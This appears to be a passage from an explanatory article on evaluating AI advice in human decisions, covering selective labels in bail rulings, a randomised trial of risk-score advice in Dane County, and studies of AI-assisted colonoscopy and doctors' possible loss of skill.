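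The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advised person worked alone. A fairer test would give the advised group a second reader too. In a real hospital, the second doctor might also guess that a case is disputed and judge it differently.

The procedure has a clear advantage for accountability because, on a yes-or-no question, every final answer has the support of at least one person who judged the case without the AI's influence. A hospital could also reserve its most experienced doctors for the disputed cases. In the simulation, the weakest third of decision makers gained 17 points over AI advice when the second person came from the strongest third, though much of that gain came from having the better doctor make the decision.

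### Feedback and training

A designer can also teach people about the task before they see the advice. In 2020, Vivian Lai, Han Liu and Chenhao Tan gave randomly chosen people a tutorial on the signs of a fake review before they judged the hotel reviews. The tutorials were based on research or on examples explained by a model, and they improved accuracy whether or not people had the model's help during the task. Such training takes time only once, while a forcing design takes time on every case. But teaching people to do the task better doesn't necessarily teach them to recognize when the model is wrong.

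Outcome feedback can also teach people about the model. Kokje and colleagues describe a 2018 face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann in which people learned after each pair whether they had been right. People relied on the advice more after it had repeatedly been correct. This helps if the model stays accurate, but it could also make people less alert to its mistakes.

When people predict re-arrest, feedback seems to matter even without a model's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that people were considerably less accurate in studies without immediate feedback, but calls such feedback unrealistic because judges don't get it. In the 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people's ratings of their own accuracy were related to their real accuracy only in the part with feedback. That part also came first and had no advice, so feedback may not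 be the only reason for the difference. Still, people who can't tell how accurate they are will find it hard to judge when a model is likely to do better.

These experiments could give feedback within seconds because the researchers already knew the answers. A radiologist may wait weeks for surgery to confirm a torn meniscus, and may never find out if nobody operates.

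## Judging recommendations in real use

A judge's bail decision can make it impossible to learn the right answer, just as a decision not to operate on a knee can. Court records will show whether the police rearrested a defendant whom the judge released, but nobody learns what would have happened if a detained defendant had been released.

Researchers call this problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, selective labels. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in 2017 using bail decisions, but it is common elsewhere. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that earlier bail decisions hide the same outcomes that risk scores are supposed to predict.

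### How missing outcomes distort a comparison

Suppose 200 defendants have identical records. A model that uses only those records gives them all the same score and recommends releasing them all. The judge also sees who has family in the courtroom. Of the 100 with family there, 10 would be re-arrested if released, compared with 60 of the 100 without. The judge releases those with family there and detains the rest.

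A decision is a mistake if it releases someone who is then re-arrested, or detains someone who would not have been re-arrested if released. An analyst counting the mistakes can't see which detained people would have been re-arrested. Their records are the same as those of the released group, 10% of whom were re-arrested, so the analyst assumes the same rate for the detained group.

| | Judge's mistakes | Model's mistakes |
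|---|---|---|
| In reality | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 + 60 = 70 |
| By the analyst's assumption | 10 + 90 = 100 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

The model makes 40% more mistakes than the judge, though it appears to make only a fifth as many. If the judge had detained people for something irrelevant, such as a surly manner, the two groups would have had the same re-arrest rate and the analyst would have been right. The records don't show whether the judge's reasons were relevant.

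Better statistics can't fully solve the problem of missing outcomes. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method of filling them in relies on assumptions that nobody can verify. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the problem is worse when the judge sees information that the algorithm lacks.

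*Man and machine*, the 2026 review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the best-known attempt to work around this problem, a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. The courts they studied assigned cases to judges at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The behavior of people lenient judges released therefore gave some indication of how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers tried a range of assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. In their simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

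A judge may also have aims that the comparison leaves out, such as helping a defendant keep a job. The review calls this the omitted payoff problem. This problem was smaller in Kleinberg's study because the law required those judges to consider only the risk of flight or re-arrest. But the simulations replaced the judge with the algorithm, so they can't show what judges would have done with its advice.

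### Giving the advice at random

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler way to test advice. The model makes a recommendation in every case, but the judge sees it only in a randomly chosen half. The judge decides every case, so the method works even where the law doesn't allow a machine to decide.

They used it in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the person must deposit money to be released (cash bail) or can be released without a deposit (a signature bond). A signature bond is a mistake if the person is re-arrested, and cash bail is a mistake if the person would not have been re-arrested on a signature bond.

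The number of needless cash bails is unknown, but the method can still measure how advice changes it. Here are some made-up results for 1,000 people in each group:

| | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, not re-arrested | 600 | 620 |
| Signature bond, re-arrested | 150 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 240 |

1. The number of mistaken signature bonds is visible in both groups. It fell by 10.
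2. Let *N* be the number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance.
3. The judge alone gave 600 of these people a signature bond, so *N* − 600 got needless cash bail. With advice, the number was *N* − 620.
4. The difference is 20, whatever *N* is. Advice therefore prevented 30 mistakes in all.

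In general, with the two kinds of mistake weighted differently,

change in loss = (FN₁ − FN₀) − ℓ × (TN₁ − TN₀)

FN is the share of people who got a signature bond and were re-arrested, and TN is the share who got one and were not. The subscript is 1 with advice and 0 without. ℓ is a value judgement about how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a signature bond that ends in re-arrest. Everything else on the right comes from court records.

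The total number of mistakes remains uncertain. In the example, *N* could be anything from 620 to 850, so the judge alone made between 170 and 400 mistakes. The trial can show that advice prevented 30 of them, but not how good the judge is.

The method relies on two assumptions besides random assignment. The first is that advice affects what defendants do only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told them their score and this changed their behaviour. The second is that advice in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. The same judge handled cases with and without advice, and could have learned from the scores to assess cases in the same way without them. That would have made decisions in the two groups more alike and hidden some of the effect. The researchers used only first arrests to make this assumption more plausible.

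### What the trial can show about the model alone

No group in the trial had its bail set by the score alone. But the researchers knew what the score recommended in every case, so they could compare it with the judge's decisions. These are the counts for the 943 cases without advice, from the 2024 version of the paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues:

| | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
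|---|---|---|
| Judge gives signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge sets cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In the 659 cases where the judge and the score agree, both are right or both are wrong, so these cases don't affect the comparison. In the 195 cases where only the score recommended cash bail, the judge gave the defendants a signature bond, and the records show whether they were re-arrested. In the other 89 disagreements, the judge set cash bail, and nobody knows how many of the defendants would have been re-arrested on a signature bond, so the judge could have been right in any number of these cases, from none to all 89, and the score right in the rest.

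Data from this group alone therefore narrow the difference in error rates between the score and the judge only to a range about 19 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range by also using the cases with advice. It would be narrower still if the judge and the score agreed more often.

The trial therefore gives a single estimate of how the judge with advice compares with the judge alone. It gives only upper and lower limits on how the score compares with the judge, and on the total error rate of either.

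The same gap affects a check that works well in experiments, counting how many of a person's overrides are right. With advice, the judge overruled the score 232 times, but the outcome that would show whether the judge was right is known for only 162 of those cases. In the other 70, the judge was stricter than the score, so a court that audited only overrides with known outcomes could not tell how often the judge was needlessly strict.

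### The results of the bail trial

The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system based on age and criminal history. It rates the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, and a fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

Seeing the advice changed the judge's decisions a little. The decisions matched the score's recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge couldn't see it and 75.5% when the judge could. The share of people who got cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the advice and 25.6% with it, so the advice mainly affected which people got cash bail.

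Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make the decisions significantly more accurate. There was no significant change in either kind of mistake, both for all defendants together and for men, women, white and non-white defendants separately. The results for missed court dates and violent crime were similar.

The score alone would have set needless cash bail significantly more often than the judge did. The two mostly didn't differ significantly in how many signature bonds ended in re-arrest. Which is better overall therefore depends on how bad each mistake is. For new crimes, the judge was clearly better if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in re-arrest. For violent crimes, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, neither was clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

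They also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge. It would also have set far more needless cash bail than the judge. This is weak evidence about current models, but any model with only those inputs would lack what the judge learns at the hearing.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the judge should see the score. Their best rule was to show it only for defendants with a warning for violence and fairly high scores on the other two risks. This rule would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

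These results are interim. They cover about 40% of the cases in the trial and come from one county and one tool, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method. The definition of a mistake is also debatable, because some people would be re-arrested whether or not they had to pay bail. Setting bail for them counts as correct even though it does not prevent the re-arrest. Identifying those people would require stronger assumptions.

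### Three separate questions

*Man and machine* separates three questions that people often confuse: whether a model predicts well, whether it predicts better than the person, and whether its advice improves the person's decisions. A model can succeed on one and still fail on the next. The review compares these questions to the stages of drug testing, where a drug found to be safe may still fail to help patients.

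On the first question, the review finds that risk scores have some predictive power. In studies of six pretrial tools, a person who went on to reoffend or miss court had a higher score than one who didn't in 64% to 73% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The evidence is mixed on whether algorithms make better decisions than judges. Kleinberg's algorithm did much better than judges in simulations, while the Wisconsin score was harsher than the judge without being clearly more accurate. In a 2024 reanalysis of Kleinberg's data, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges' decisions where they make such mistakes improved the results, but whether replacing all their decisions was better depended on how bad each kind of error is.

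On the third question, the review concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A meta-analysis of 22 studies found small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that a sentencing score influenced judges less over time. The review cites this as a reason to worry less about automation bias in court, though it covers few tools and mostly American courts.

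Judges often overrule risk scores, and some do it well. Victoria Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended and others made worse ones. Both groups used information that the algorithm lacked, as in Meehl's story of the broken leg. The judges who did better were less likely to release people whose case files described aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, even though such an address does little to predict whether someone will reoffend or miss court.

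Medical researchers sometimes answer two of the three questions in the same paper. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, first tested a model on 1,357 consecutive patients in a hospital's routine work. On average, it ranked a positive case above a negative one about 92% of the time. Eight pathologists then judged 658 cases both with and without the model, at least four weeks apart. They were right 91.7% of the time with it and 83.2% without it. The first result shows that the model predicts well on real patients, and the second shows that its advice helps pathologists in a test. Neither shows whether pathologists who use it every day make better decisions.

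### Field evidence from colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Some outcomes are missing here too, because nobody can count the adenomas that a doctor overlooks. Random assignment helps, as it did in the bail trial, because it tends to make the groups similar. If patients examined with AI and those examined without it have about the same number of adenomas, doctors who find more must be missing fewer.

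Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. When Zhou's hospital, at Stanford, tried the software in ordinary practice for three months, the rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the hospital didn't keep the software. That study was much smaller and can't rule out a worthwhile gain. The results may also differ because doctors in a trial can see whether the AI is on and may try harder to find what it marks.

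A higher detection rate matters only if it prevents cancer. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that long-term studies of cancer deaths are still lacking. It also reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may cause patients extra procedures and worry without preventing any cancer.

### Do doctors lose skill?

Advice may also change how well people work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied this at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres then used it on randomly scheduled days. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

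Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study compares two periods, so the random schedule doesn't make it a randomised test of skill loss. The patients differed somewhat between them, and Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking for growths, which strongly affects how many they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas didn't change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill, and lists seasonal variation and other trends as possible explanations for the result.

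*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 routine examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

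| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. They appeared to keep part of the gain after the AI was removed, but this effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination, because doctors who already found more polyps did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. The trial found no evidence that the inexperienced doctors had learned from the AI or lost skill.

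The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31% (interval 11% to 47%). The Norwegian results rule out a drop of 31% in either group of doctors, but not one of 15%, which is within the Polish interval. In the Norwegian study, every doctor also went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over time could have hidden a drop, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did only 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, is also reassuring.

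If skill loss is real, it could also make trials overstate the benefit of the advice. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they get AI. A year later, they find them in 28% with AI and 22% without it. A trial that switches the AI on and off at that point would show a gain of six percentage points, although patients are no better off than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the benefit in earlier trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing which doctors in those trials had already used AI.

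### What a deployer needs to record

Most organisations that use a model could find out whether its advice helps, but only if they start keeping the right records before they introduce it. The variables in the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues are a good starting point:

| Record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the person saw the advice, as decided at random | To compare decisions with and without advice |
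| What the model recommended in every case, shown or not, and which version made the recommendation | To compare the model with the person |
| The facts of the case | To find out where advice helps |
| The decision, the time it took and any answer given before the advice | To see what the advice changed and what it cost |
| What happened afterwards | To tell right decisions from wrong ones |
| Who decided, and how long they had used the model | To detect learning or loss of skill |

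Organisations are most likely to neglect the comparison group. Once a hospital has paid for software, it will usually leave it on for every patient, and then has nothing to compare the results with. Withholding advice at random is hard to object to while nobody knows whether the advice helps, though it may seem unfair. In the Polish study, examinations with and without AI were both routine care, and the researchers considered it ethically acceptable to switch between them.

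The hospital should also measure how its doctors perform before they first use the model. It can then check for a loss of skill by comparing those results with how they later perform without it. If some departments start using the model months after others, the hospital can use the late starters to estimate whether performance would have changed without the model.

Judging recommendations in real use takes many cases. If doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients, a hospital needs nearly 1,400 examinations with the model's advice and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%. A small clinic would have to pool its records with those of other clinics.

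Evaluators can recover some missing outcomes with reasonable effort. A hospital that wants to know how many torn menisci its radiologists miss could invite a random sample of patients with a "no tear" report for another scan a few months later. A court would have to release people it would otherwise detain to get the equivalent data, so it can usually learn only whether advice changed the number of mistakes.
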